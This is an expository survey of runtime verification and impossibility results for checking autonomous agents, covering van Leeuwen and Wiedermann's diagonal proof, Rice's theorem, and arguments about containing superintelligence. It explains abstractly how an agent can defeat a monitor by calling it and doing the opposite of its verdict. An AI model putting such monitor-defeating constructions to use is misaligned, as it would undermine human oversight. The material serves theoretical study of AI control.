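# Runtime verification of interactions between autonomous agents, and why no universal checker can exist

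## What a runtime monitor does, and what "undecidable" means

Runtime verification is the branch of computer science concerned with checking a system while it runs. A runtime monitor reads the events that the system produces and reports whether they satisfy a stated property. The field grew out of model checking, which examines every possible execution of a model of the system before the real system runs. Leucker and Schallhart argued in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (2008) that checking in advance becomes almost impossible when software consists of autonomous agents acting under contracts, because the system's behaviour then depends heavily on the agents involved. An agent here is a program, possibly in a robot body, that senses its situation, chooses an action and acts without step-by-step human direction.

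Suppose robot B has stopped at a junction where a right turn is illegal. Another robot, A, sends it a message, either "go left" or "go right", and an observer must say whether A acted legally. Inciting an illegal act is usually illegal too, so "go left" is a legal message here and "go right" is not. The verdict doesn't depend on what B does next, because A has sent the message even if B ignores it. This case combines two examples from *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021).

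"Legal", in this sense, is an interaction property, meaning a property of what one agent does to another. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann distinguish it from properties of a single robot's conduct in general, such as "A always obeys the law". They also let the verdict depend on the observer. Two observers may read the traffic code differently, as long as each always reaches a yes or a no.

The observer follows the encounter as a trace, which is the sequence of observable events in one run. For example, B stops at the junction, A sends "go right", and B turns right. A prefix is the part of a trace from its beginning up to some moment, and anyone watching a live system sees only a prefix.

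### Three tasks

"Did A act legally?" can be three different questions, depending on when the observer answers and what information it has. Much of the later disagreement comes from treating them as one.

**Judging a program before it runs.** The observer has A's code and must say whether A will ever send an illegal message, in any situation. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a version of this task in which an AI assistant writes small programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code alone which may run.

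**Predicting the next action.** A is now running and B is at the junction. The observer has both robots' programs, their internal states and a description of the junction, and must say whether the message A is about to send will be legal. The message does not exist yet, so the observer has to work out what A's program will compute. For most robots, running a copy of the planning code on the same data seems to be enough. But van Leeuwen and Wiedermann proved that no checker can do this task correctly for every pair of robots in their model. Their definition is slightly unclear about timing, since it refers to the action that A "is or will be taking", but their checker has to predict the action because it receives only the programs, states and situation as inputs.

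**Inspecting an action already chosen.** A has chosen "go right" and sent the message, which may already have arrived. The observer no longer needs A's code, only the message, the facts about the junction and the traffic rules. *RV4JaCa* (Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor of this kind, tested on a system of agents that helps hospital staff allocate beds. One component picks up every message between agents, and a second converts it and passes it to the monitor. The monitor then reports whether the message breaks the protocol for the conversation, for instance because the human user changed the subject before the agents had finished with the last one. A dedicated agent can then warn the others. A monitor that can also hold a message back is a gate. Inspection can still be difficult, because somebody has to apply the rule to the message and some rules are vague, but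 it doesn't require predicting what a program will do.

### Safety and liveness

How much a monitor can conclude from a prefix depends on the property. Leucker and Schallhart recommend three verdicts. The monitor reports a violation if no continuation of the prefix could satisfy the property, satisfaction if every continuation would, and "inconclusive" otherwise. With only two verdicts, the monitor would have to report "satisfied" even when the next event could violate the property.

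*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the standard division of properties. A safety property rules out some bad event that nothing later can remedy. Formally, P is a safety property if every infinite run σ that violates P has a prefix α such that αβ violates P for every continuation β. For example, "A never sends the key to an outsider" is a safety property. If A sends the key to an outsider at the fortieth event, every run that begins with those forty events violates the property.

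A liveness property requires that something good eventually happen. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite prefix α has some continuation β such that αβ satisfies P. For example, "B answers every request from A" is a liveness property because B could still reply even after A has waited for a thousand events. "B answers every request within ten seconds" is instead a safety property, because no later event can undo a missed deadline.

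Many properties combine safety and liveness. In "A sends no directions until B asks for them, and B eventually asks", the first clause is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

A monitor can catch A sending the key to an outsider at the moment it happens, but it can never conclude that A will keep behaving well, however long A has done so. If the run never ends and new requests may always arrive, the monitor can never reach a verdict either way on "B answers every request", because whatever has happened so far, B might answer everything from then on or leave the next request unanswered forever.

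*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a small theorem about runs that may stop at any point or go on for ever, and monitors that never retract a verdict. Such a monitor can always be right and reach a verdict on every run only if the property holds for all runs or for none. This is because a run in which nothing happens is also a run, so the monitor must give a verdict before the first event. It can't retract that verdict, so it gives the same one to every run. If every run is infinite, some other properties can be monitored this way too. For example, a monitor can give a firm verdict on "The first message is a greeting" as soon as the first message arrives.

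So far, the monitor has lacked information because it has not seen the future. If A is deterministic, an observer with A's complete code and everything A will receive has enough information to determine all of A's future behaviour. Undecidability concerns the remaining difficulty of extracting the answer from that information.

### The halting problem

A problem is decidable if some procedure always finishes and always gives the right answer. The halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever, is undecidable. To see why, suppose a procedure T could solve it for every program. We could then write a program P that first runs T on P's own code. If T returns "stops", P goes into an endless loop, and if T returns "does not stop", P stops at once. T is wrong about P in both cases, so no such procedure can exist.

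Strachey (1965) printed the argument in roughly this form in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. Alan Turing had explained a proof to him in 1953, but Strachey had forgotten the details. Readers sometimes suspect a trick in the step where P refers to itself, which Pérez-Acle's version avoids. That version numbers all programs and defines G as the program that takes a number n, runs the supposed procedure on program n with input n, and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. G also has a number, and the procedure fails on G when the input is that number. Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, had a computer program check a proof of the theorem after they supplied the main definitions and intermediate steps.

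"Undecidable" describes the whole infinite family of questions, and individual questions in it can still be answerable. For example, anyone can see that a program that only prints one word will stop. The theorem shows that no single method works for all programs.

### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, showed that nearly every question about a program's behaviour is undecidable, not only whether it stops. If a property depends on what a program does and not on how it is written, and some programs have it while others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. Rice stated his theorem for the sets of numbers that programs generate. Pérez-Acle proves a counterpart for visible actions, which is closer to the case of agents.

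The proof is a reduction, which shows that anyone who could decide the property could also decide halting. Suppose the property is "sends the key to an outsider". A program that never does anything visible lacks this property, and some other program, q, has it. For any program M, we can build a program r that runs M silently and then behaves exactly like q if M stops. If M never stops, r does nothing visible, so r sends the key if and only if M stops. Deciding whether r has the property would therefore decide whether M stops, which no procedure can do for every M. The same construction works for any other property, with q chosen so that exactly one of q and the silent program has it.

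The argument needs an extra step for robots, because their programs never finish. They keep taking in new data and must produce an action in every cycle. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann therefore have their robot simulate M one hundred steps per cycle while following the rules. If M stops, the robot switches to behaviour that will eventually break the rules. The robot always follows the rules exactly when M never stops, and no algorithm can decide this for every robot of this kind. The construction needs unlimited memory, since the record of M's computation may keep growing, and van Leeuwen and Wiedermann concede that this is too strong an assumption in practice.

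All of this concerns judging a program over its whole future. It does not directly apply to a message that has already been written. It also does not settle the question of prediction, because a robot's planning step always finishes in van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's model. They used a separate argument for prediction that does not rely on the halting problem.

### Decidable and confirmable

The halting problem is easy for programs that stop, because running one long enough proves that it does. If a program never stops, the wait never ends, and no amount of waiting settles the question. Computer scientists therefore distinguish decidable sets from those that are merely confirmable. A set is confirmable if some procedure eventually answers yes for every member and never for a non-member, though it may run forever on non-members. Pérez-Acle compares such a procedure to a smoke alarm, which is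 conclusive only when it rings.

The programs that stop form a confirmable set, but the programs that never stop do not. If both sets were confirmable, one could decide whether any program halts by alternating between the two confirming procedures until one of them answered yes, which is impossible because halting is undecidable.

The same asymmetry appears when a gatekeeper judges programs. In Pérez-Acle's example, programs are forbidden to open a safe. The gatekeeper can confirm that a program breaks this rule by running it until the safe opens, but no procedure can confirm every program that keeps the rule. One of Pérez-Acle's programs searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. It is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program will pass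 any practical test, but certifying it would require proving the conjecture.

"Every request is answered" is harder to check, because no procedure can confirm every program that satisfies it or every program that violates it. Suppose a program responds to request number n by simulating M for n steps, then answers if M is still running and hangs otherwise. It answers every request exactly when M never stops, so a procedure that confirmed every program satisfying the property would also confirm every M that never stops, which is impossible. A second program waits for M to stop before answering any request. It leaves requests unanswered exactly when M never stops, so a procedure that confirmed every violation is impossible for the same reason.

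A time limit makes the question decidable in principle. We can find out whether a program opens the safe within its first million steps by running it for a million steps and checking.

The theorems are proved, and nobody in the dispute contests them. People differ over which real monitors they cover.

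## The proof that no checker can judge every interaction

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann prove that no checker can correctly predict every robot's next message. They construct a robot that calls the checker on its own case and then sends whichever message makes the checker's prediction wrong.

Most of the effort in the proof goes into defining the model, which has to allow such a robot as a valid program. The robot also has to put exactly the same question to the checker as the observer does, because a checker can correctly give different answers to different questions.

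### The robots

Each robot has a control program, an internal state (its working data) and a situation (what it senses of its surroundings). Robots with the same program are of the same "sort". A group may contain several robots of one sort, usually in different states and places. Programs are finite strings in a shared programming language, and an algorithm can check whether a string is a valid program.

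After starting up, a robot repeats a cycle for as long as it is on. In each pass, it updates its data on its surroundings and nearby robots, plans what to do, and acts. Each pass must end, so a valid program contains no inner loop that might run forever.

The planning part consists of blocks of commands, one for each line of action under consideration, and a supervisor that selects which blocks to execute on each pass. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann don't specify how the supervisor chooses, but they require it to be fair, meaning that every block has a non-zero chance of being selected across the circumstances in which it is eligible. So if a robot contains a command to give illegal advice, it must execute that command at some point.

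One robot "targets" another when it sets out to send a message meant to make the other do something, usually with bad effects. For example, it might send "go left" or "go right" to the robot that has stopped at the junction. The sender can read the program, current state and situation of any robot it can target. The observer can recognise targeting when it happens and has access to everything in both robots' control units, so the checker does not lack information about the present.

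Programmers in the model may also combine parts of valid programs into new ones, provided that each pass still ends. Every valid program runs on some robot in the group. The robots don't learn, but Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann argue that this doesn't limit the result, since an impossibility proved for robots with fixed programs still holds in a group where other robots could learn.

### Exceptional situations

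Each application of the model comes with a list, H, of situations that count as exceptional. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's examples are a medical operating room, the cabin of an orbiting spacecraft, the approach to a traffic light, and the trolley problem, in which somebody must choose which of two groups of people a runaway vehicle will hit. In every situation on the list, the robot can choose between an action the observer approves of and one the observer does not.

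If the target's situation is on the list H, the sender's program must compute the message only from the target's program, state and situation. Otherwise, the message may depend on any information available to the sender, including its own state and surroundings. Each program has at most one block for targeting robots in situations on H and at most one for targeting robots in other situations, so the observer can always tell which block to examine.

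Suppose the junction is on H. Then two robots with the same program must send the same message to the robot at the junction, even if one is late for a delivery and the other has time to spare. Robots with different programs may send it different messages.

### What the checker has to do

For an interaction property P, such as "the message is legal", a P-module is any hardware or software tool that judges the message one robot is about to send to another. For listed situations, the module is written Mod(X, Y, q, S), where X is the sender's program, Y is the target's program, q is the target's state as the sender senses it, and S is the target's situation. It returns "yes" if the message will satisfy P and "no" if it will not.

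The module must be right for all programs, states and situations. These are its only inputs, so its answer can't depend on the history of the encounter or on who calls it. It must answer in finite time and may not return "I don't know". Each observer has its own module, which only has to match that observer's judgement.

The proof applies to non-trivial properties, as van Leeuwen and Wiedermann define them. A property P is non-trivial for a situation Z if there are two meaningful messages, chosen based only on Z, such that for every sender and target, in any state, sending the first message satisfies P and sending the second violates it. P is non-trivial overall if it is non-trivial for at least one situation on H.

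At the junction, "go left" and "go right" are such a pair as long as the right turn is illegal for everyone. If the traffic code let ambulances turn right, "go right" would be a legal message to an ambulance, and the junction would no longer qualify. A realistic code would presumably still be non-trivial, because one qualifying situation is enough and some other junction would provide it.

Finally, a P-module is feasible if every call finishes within time and memory bounds that depend only on the size of its inputs. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's main result is about robots whose memory is limited in a similar way, by the size of their program and of their data about the situation. A feasible module needs little enough time and memory that such a robot can use it as part of its own planning, and the proof relies on this.

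### Program A

Suppose that a feasible module for "legal" exists. Take the program of any working robot and rewrite only the block for targeting robots in listed situations. The result is what van Leeuwen and Wiedermann call program A. In simplified form, with the junction as the chosen situation, the new block is:

```
when targeting a robot that runs program B, in state q,
and its situation Z is on the list H:

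    if Z is the junction, and B is no longer than program A:
        fetch B
        answer := Mod(B, B, q, Z)
        if answer is "yes":  message := "go right"
        if answer is "no":   message := "go left"
    otherwise:
        message := whatever the original program computes
```

The opening lines come from the original program. Every robot senses its target's program, state and situation, so program A has access to B, q and Z.

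The "if" line checks that the target is at the junction and, to save memory, compares the lengths of the two programs in bits. The robot may need to store a copy of B, and it can only be sure of having room if B is no longer than its own program.

The call to the module has B in both of the first two places, so the module must decide whether the sender's message would be legal in an imaginary encounter where the sender runs the same program as the robot now at the junction. Program A doesn't refer to itself anywhere in this call and needs no copy of its own code. It takes whatever program it finds in the target and puts it in both places, much as the program G in the halting proof applied each program to its own number.

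The next two lines reverse the answer. If the imaginary message would be legal, program A selects "go right", which is illegal. If the imaginary message would be illegal, it selects "go left", which is legal. The acting part of the cycle then sends the selected message.

In all other cases, a robot with program A behaves exactly like the robot it came from. The new block contains no loops, it preserves the rule of one block for listed situations, and every step fits in the robot's memory because the module is feasible. Program A is therefore valid, and some robot in the group runs it.

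With most targets, no paradox arises. Imagine two simple programs, Helper and Prankster, both shorter than program A. Helper always sends "go left" to a robot at the junction, and Prankster always sends "go right". The table shows whether the message is legal for each combination.

| Sender | Target runs Helper | Target runs Prankster | Target runs program A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | legal | legal | legal |
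| Prankster | illegal | illegal | illegal |
| Program A | illegal | legal | ? |

When program A targets Helper, it calls the module on Helper targeting Helper, gets "yes" and sends "go right". The module can predict this correctly because the observer's question is about program A targeting Helper, which is a different question from program A's and has a different answer. Each entry in the bottom row is the opposite of the diagonal entry in the same column. The entry marked "?" is in the bottom row and also on the diagonal, so it would have to be the opposite of itself. Proofs of this form are called diagonal arguments because they use the diagonal in this way.

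### When program A meets program A

Suppose the robot at the junction and the robot that targets it both run program A. The observer calls Mod(A, A, q, junction) to find out whether the coming message will be legal, where q is the junction robot's state.

If the module returns "yes", the message should be legal. The sender then runs its block. The target is at the junction and the two programs have the same length, so both tests succeed. The target's program is A, so the sender's call is also Mod(A, A, q, junction), and it also returns "yes". The sender therefore sends "go right", which is illegal, so the module was wrong.

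If the module returns "no", the message should be illegal. But the sender makes the same call, gets "no" and sends "go left", which is legal, so the module is wrong again.

The module can give only two answers, and fairness guarantees that the sender will eventually execute this block. Therefore, no feasible module can be right about every encounter at the junction. This is van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's Lemma 1 applied to the junction; the lemma covers any listed situation for which P is non-trivial.

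Improving the module doesn't escape the argument. If a new module handled program A correctly, a new program that calls that module would defeat it. The construction can start from any working robot, so many programs defeat each module, although they all depend on the same trick.

### What the list H is for

The contradiction arises because the observer and the sender make the same call, which the list H ensures. If the junction were not on H, a message could depend on the sender's state and surroundings, and the module would need them as extra inputs. The observer would supply the sender's actual state, but program A would have to supply a state for its imaginary sender, and the two might not match. Even if program A supplied its own current state, that state would change during the call. The module could then return "yes" to one call and "no" to the other and be right both times.

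In a listed situation, the module needs only the two programs and the target's state and situation, so the sender's state doesn't matter. These inputs are the same for the observer and the sender.

The proof could probably do without the list H, although Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann call its use essential for technical reasons. Program A could instead assume one fixed state and one fixed set of surroundings for its imaginary sender. Its message would then be the same whatever state it was really in, so a correct module would have to give the same verdict for all of those states, including the fixed one. The same contradiction follows, as long as a robot with program A can actually be in the fixed state when it sends a message. H does look artificial, since a real robot's advice usually depends on its own goals and memory, but an objection to H alone would not weaken the result much.

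### "Algorithmic or otherwise"

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann state their result for any deterministic module, "algorithmic or otherwise". Earlier work on robot ethics relied on the limits of algorithms. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, constructed a dilemma in which a robot can act correctly only if it can solve the halting problem for another agent's program. A device that solved the halting problem would remove that obstacle, but it wouldn't help against program A.

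The proof treats the module as a black box, assuming only that it always answers, gives the same answer to the same inputs, and is available to robots as well as to the observer. The proof would also cover a panel of human judges that always ruled the same way on the same facts and that robots could contact before sending their messages.

Such a broad claim is possible because robots must be able to call the module. In *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, Ord and Kieu responded to critics who had argued that hypothetical machines that can solve the halting problem for ordinary computers are self-contradictory. They replied that a diagonal argument produces a contradiction only when machines of some type can compute the reversed answers about their own type. A more powerful machine can answer every question about ordinary programs without contradiction, because those programs can't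 use its answers.

They list seven properties that no class of machines can have all at once. Among them are the ability to branch on a condition, closure under composition, and the ability to compute what any machine in the class does when applied to its own code. The robots in the 2021 model can already branch, read each other's programs and combine program parts, but they have no general way to work out what a program does when it meets itself. A P-module that robots can call would give them one, at least for the two messages at the junction. They would then have all seven properties, which is a contradiction. This would not follow if robots couldn't call the module, so whether real agents can call their checkers is a central question about how far the theorem applies.

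### What happens to a checker that simulates

The most natural module runs a copy of the sender's planning code to see what message it produces. This works well for Helper and Prankster. When program A targets program A, the module runs the sender's code until it reaches the call to the module. To get past that call, it has to start a second simulation of the same encounter, which reaches the same call and starts a third, without end. The module never returns an answer, so it isn't a P-module. The real sender would also hang, waiting for the same answer.

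Limiting the depth of the simulation ensures that the module always answers, but the answer can still be wrong. Suppose the module stops after a thousand nested simulations and returns "yes" at the innermost level. The simulated sender one level up receives "yes" and selects "go right", so that level returns "no". The answers keep alternating up to the outermost level, which returns "yes" to the observer. The real sender makes the same call, also gets "yes" after a thousand levels, and sends "go right", which makes the module's answer wrong.

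A random cut-off can also end the regress. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies games in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code. It discusses Oesterheld's program for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and cooperates if the simulated opponent does. When two copies meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without starting a new simulation, which ends the chain.

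The method becomes harder with more players. In a three-player game, each program must simulate the other two, so every simulation would start 2 − 2ε new ones on average, and the number of simulations can grow without limit when ε is small. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive, which forces each simulation to be shallower than the one that started it.

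A module with a random cut-off would almost always answer, but it would not be deterministic. The observer might get "yes" while the sender gets "no" and sends "go left", which would make the observer's answer right. This breaks the proof as it stands, but it doesn't make the module reliable. Suppose that when program A targets program A, the module returns "yes" with probability p, independently on each call. The observer's answer is right only if it differs from the sender's, so on this encounter the module is right with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. If the sender could obtain the same random numbers as the observer, their answers would always agree and the module would always be wrong.

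### The theorem and its corollaries

Theorem 2 extends Lemma 1 to checkers in general. For any non-trivial interaction property P, no feasible module can correctly decide, for all robots, states and situations, whether one robot's action towards another satisfies P. This follows because a module that could judge all interactions could also judge the special case of targeting in a listed situation, which Lemma 1 rules out.

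The proof rules out only feasible checkers. If robots have little memory, a checker that needs far more memory than any robot has, such as a large computer that simulates small robots, may still be right about all of them, because program A could not run it. Corollary 2 removes the limit on the robots' memory. They can then call any module, whatever resources it needs, so no P-module exists at all.

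Pérez-Acle shows that when programs have a time limit, any checker that is always right must take nearly the full time limit on some program. The proof uses the same kind of program as before, one that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of the checker's verdict.

Corollary 3 applies the theorem to the property "ethical". Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suppose that H contains a dilemma like the trolley problem, in which a robot can go left or right. They require the observer to judge one option ethical and the other not, and they assume that telling a robot to take the unethical option is itself unethical. "Go left" and "go right" then form the required pair. The corollary doesn't need a dilemma as hard as the trolley problem, where many people would say that neither option is clearly right. A situation in which a robot could be told to run someone over for no reason would also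 work.

For "legal", they put on H the situations in which a robot could do something illegal, so that another robot can either incite it to do so or not. They say the argument also covers robots that could illegally pass false or inappropriate information to third parties.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann conclude that observers cannot rely on an "ethical governor", a module that verifies that robots' interactions are always ethical. This follows for a governor that has to predict a robot's message. Whether it also follows for a governor that inspects the message after the robot has chosen it is a separate question.

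*Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), lists the work as a proven result and describes it as an extension of Rice's theorem to robot programs. That description fits the conclusion of Theorem 2 better than its proof. Like Rice's theorem, Theorem 2 covers every non-trivial property, but its proof, unlike Rice's, doesn't use the halting problem.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen published a follow-up, *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (2022), in a Springer volume. Utrecht University's *Joint Papers on Computation* lists the 2021 work only as a technical report. In the follow-up, they describe the earlier results as "initial observations". They drop the list H and the pair of messages, and define a property as non-trivial if some robots satisfy it and others do not. They also study a different task, which is to judge a robot's behaviour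 over its whole future, including when the verifier can first test the robot for a while.

### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Non-triviality is sufficient for the 2021 result, but van Leeuwen and Wiedermann point out that Theorem 2 is not an "if and only if" statement. They think it likely that checkers must also fail in many circumstances that their definition of non-triviality leaves out. A property that is trivial in their sense may therefore still have no checker.

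Whether P is non-trivial also depends on the observer, who decides which messages satisfy it. If the observer accepts every possible message in every situation on H, P is trivial, and a module that always returns "yes" checks it correctly. Triviality also depends on which situations are on H, so the same traffic code could be non-trivial in one application and trivial in another.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann therefore suggest that ethical rules for robots should leave no room for meaningful differences of opinion, and they give the rules of chess as an example of well-designed rules. This advice doesn't seem to follow from their definition. The rules of chess are entirely clear, but in nearly every position a robot could recommend either a legal move or an illegal one, and that is all non-triviality requires if the position is on H. Clear rules make it easier to judge a message once it exists,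 but not to predict which message a program will send.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann also defend the assumption that programmers can combine program parts freely. They argue that without it, the programming framework would not be general enough and systematic verification would be difficult anyway. The first argument is reasonable for a theorem about robots in general. The second is less convincing, because a narrower programming language can make verification easier, and they name limiting the permitted programs as one practical workaround.

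### The assumptions

The proof uses the following assumptions.

1. The checker must be right about every valid program, including programs that somebody wrote to defeat it, and every valid program runs on some robot.
2. The checker predicts. It works from the two programs and the target's state and situation, without seeing the message.
3. The checker always returns "yes" or "no" in finite time and never abstains.
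4. The checker is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same answer.
5. A robot can call the observer's checker, or an exact copy of it, and can use the answer before it sends its message.
6. A robot can read the program, state and situation of the robot it targets.
7. Programmers can add a block that calls the checker and reverses its answer to an existing program, and the result is still a valid program.
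8. In at least one situation on H, one available message satisfies the property and another violates it, whoever the sender and the target are.
9. In situations on H, a message depends only on the sender's program and on the target's program, state and situation. A modified proof could probably drop this assumption.
10. Robots are fair, so a robot with program A does at some point target another one at the junction and execute the new block.
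11. The checker is cheap enough to run within a robot's memory (Theorem 2), or the robots' memory has no limit (Corollary 2).

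## How the diagonal arguments differ

Program A and the program that defeats any supposed halting test follow the same template. Each proof assumes a checker that answers every question of some kind, then builds an agent that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of its answer. Other proofs about robots, computer viruses and AI systems also rely on this template, but in some of them the agent never runs the checker, because the self-reference is in the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. This difference determines which checkers a proof rules out and what an agent needs to defeat them.

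### The template

The mathematician William Lawvere found a single theorem behind most arguments of this kind, and Abramsky and Zvesper's *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) states it concisely. Let f(x, y) be the answer in row x and column y of a table with one row and one column for each program, like the one for Helper, Prankster and program A. Suppose that every pattern of answers p that the system can produce appears as some row x, so that f(x, y) = p(y) for every column y. Then, by Lawvere's theorem, any rule α for changing answers leaves at least one answer unchanged.

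To prove it, we apply α to every entry on the diagonal, which gives the pattern p(y) = α(f(y, y)). By assumption, some row x contains this pattern, so f(x, y) = α(f(y, y)) for every y. In column x, this becomes f(x, x) = α(f(x, x)), so α leaves the answer f(x, x) unchanged.

Impossibility proofs use the contrapositive of the theorem. Reversing "yes" and "no" changes both answers, so the reversed diagonal can't be a row of the table. But if robots could call a perfect checker and reverse its answers, the row for program A would be the reversed diagonal. This is a contradiction, so no such checker can exist.

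Yanofsky's survey *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* derives many classical results from this scheme, including Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and the undecidability of halting. Yanofsky uses the scheme to argue that there are no real paradoxes, because each contradiction only shows that somebody had wrongly assumed there was no limit. A few diagonal arguments don't fit Lawvere's original theorem, and *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* (2021) proves it from weaker assumptions that cover more of them.

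The contradiction disappears if the checker may also answer "don't know". An agent that swaps "yes" and "no" can leave "don't know" unchanged, which provides the unchanged answer that Lawvere's theorem requires.

### Reductions from the halting problem

In a reduction, the agent changes its behaviour if some unrelated machine M halts, and needs no access to the checker. The diagonal argument appears only in the proof that the halting problem is undecidable.

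Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann use the robot that simulates M one hundred steps per cycle to prove Theorem 1 of their 2021 report, which concerns everything a single robot will ever do. They define a non-trivial property differently here than they do for messages. A property P is non-trivial if some robot program always satisfies P and a second set of actions for that program sometimes violates it. It must also be possible to swap in the second set between two cycles without interrupting the robot.

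For example, suppose a delivery robot always signals before it turns, and a second set of actions omits the signal. The new program plans its route exactly as before, but a flag in its memory selects which set of actions it uses, and the flag changes if M stops.

Like any reduction from halting, this proof rules out only checkers that are algorithms. But it holds even if the checker is kept secret, because the robot never needs the checker's answer.

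#### A version of Rice's theorem for robots

In their 2022 follow-up, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen prove a similar result with fewer assumptions about how programmers can combine programs. They describe a robot's behaviour as the set of all infinite streams of situations and responses that it could produce. A robot satisfies a property P if every stream in the set does. P is non-trivial if some robots satisfy it and others don't.

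The construction uses idle robots, which do nothing visible but can run a computation internally. There are two cases:

- **Idling satisfies P.** This is the usual case for "never breaks the traffic rules". Take some robot N that violates P. The new robot idles while it simulates M and turns into N if M stops.
- **Idling violates P.** This is the case for "answers every request" if requests keep arriving. Take some robot that satisfies P. The new robot behaves like it while simulating M, and goes idle for good if M stops.

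In both cases, the new robot satisfies P exactly when M never stops. This works only if behaviour that violates P after the switch still violates it when the robot's earlier behaviour is included. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen therefore require P to be "regular", which means that a stream that violates P must still violate it when a finite period of idling is added at the start. If the violating stream is pure idling, the same must hold when a finite period of any activity is added at the start.

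"Greets somebody in its first cycle" is not regular, because putting a greeting at the start of a stream of pure idling makes the stream satisfy the property. An observer can check this property easily by running one cycle on each of the finitely many possible inputs. But some properties that are not regular are still undecidable. "Greets somebody at least once" is not regular for the same reason, but a robot could simulate M and greet somebody only if M stops, so checking the property would require deciding whether M stops.

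Simulating M again takes unlimited memory, but Wiedermann and van Leeuwen allow the robot to hand this work to an outside computer that reports when M stops. The robot itself then needs only a little memory and a network connection. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also note that the robots satisfying P are not even confirmable, so no procedure can eventually approve every robot that satisfies P without also approving some that violate it.

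#### The engineer and the railway switch

Englert and colleagues have the robot judge a program instead of being judged itself. An engineer with a criminal past has installed new control software for a railway switch. A robot must detain the engineer until it knows whether the software could ever send a train towards workers on a closed track. It must release the engineer if the software is safe, and must not otherwise. The robot has the complete source code, so it lacks no information. In an earlier variant of the story, a guard doesn't know that the switch has rusted in place, and so shoots someone who is trying to divert a train.

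The engineer also promises that the software always finishes in time proportional to the length of its input. This rules out infinite loops but does not solve the robot's problem. The software could read an input of n symbols, simulate a machine M for n steps, and divert the train only if M stops within those steps. Every run is short, but some input triggers the disaster if and only if M eventually stops. To clear the engineer, the robot would have to consider infinitely many inputs. If the inputs had a maximum length, the robot could in principle test them all.

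Englert and colleagues worry that governments could use the theorem to excuse unlawful killings by autonomous weapons as "provably unavoidable". The theorem wouldn't support this excuse, because it implies that every algorithm fails on some programs, not that a particular weapon had to fail in a particular case.

#### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies a reduction to hypothetical AI systems far more intelligent than any human. It defines a function Harm(R, D), which must return "true" if program R harms humans when run on input D, and "false" otherwise. A second function, Control, lets R run on D only if Harm returns "false".

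They then construct a program called HaltHarm, which runs a machine T on an input I and, if T stops, executes a procedure that harms humans. HaltHarm is harmful exactly when T stops on I, so a correct version of Harm would solve the halting problem. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will cause harm.

To extend the result from all programs to a single superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any Turing machine and that its language contains at least one operation that harms humans. These assumptions aren't quite enough, because a machine could be able to simulate anything and still never carry out the harmful operation, and "harmless" would then be the right verdict for every input. The argument does work for a machine that would actually execute HaltHarm on any T and I it received, and no algorithm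 can decide which of that machine's inputs are dangerous.

Their definition of control is also narrow, because Control must permit or forbid the whole run in advance. In HaltHarm, the harm comes from a separate procedure that starts only after T stops. A mechanism that blocked this procedure when the program reached it would prevent the harm without predicting anything about T. Real harmful actions are much harder to recognise than a procedure labelled as harmful, but that difficulty is separate from the halting problem.

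Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions could reduce the error rate to any level above zero. They are less open to restricting the programs. They argue that formal verification works only for narrow classes of programs, whereas a superintelligence that helps with epidemics or climate change would need a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation. But some programs written in such a language can still be verified.

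Yampolskiy, who is generally pessimistic about controlling AI, noted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes the related argument that the result leaves room for practical work on safety.

### Direct contradictions

#### Cohen's contradictory virus

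In a direct contradiction, the agent itself consults the checker. An early example, from Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), involves one program acting on another. Cohen defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Suppose a procedure D could tell from any program's code whether it is a virus. Cohen's "contradictory virus" runs D on its own code. If D returns "virus", the program infects nothing, and if D returns "not a virus", it infects another program, so D is wrong in both cases.

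Unlike program A, the contradictory virus has to refer to its own code. It also has to contain or call D, but it needs no memory beyond what that requires. Cohen used the same trick to show that no procedure can always tell whether two versions of a virus are equivalent. Two otherwise identical versions each run the procedure on the pair. If it returns "equivalent", one prints 1 and the other prints 0, and if it returns "different", neither prints anything.

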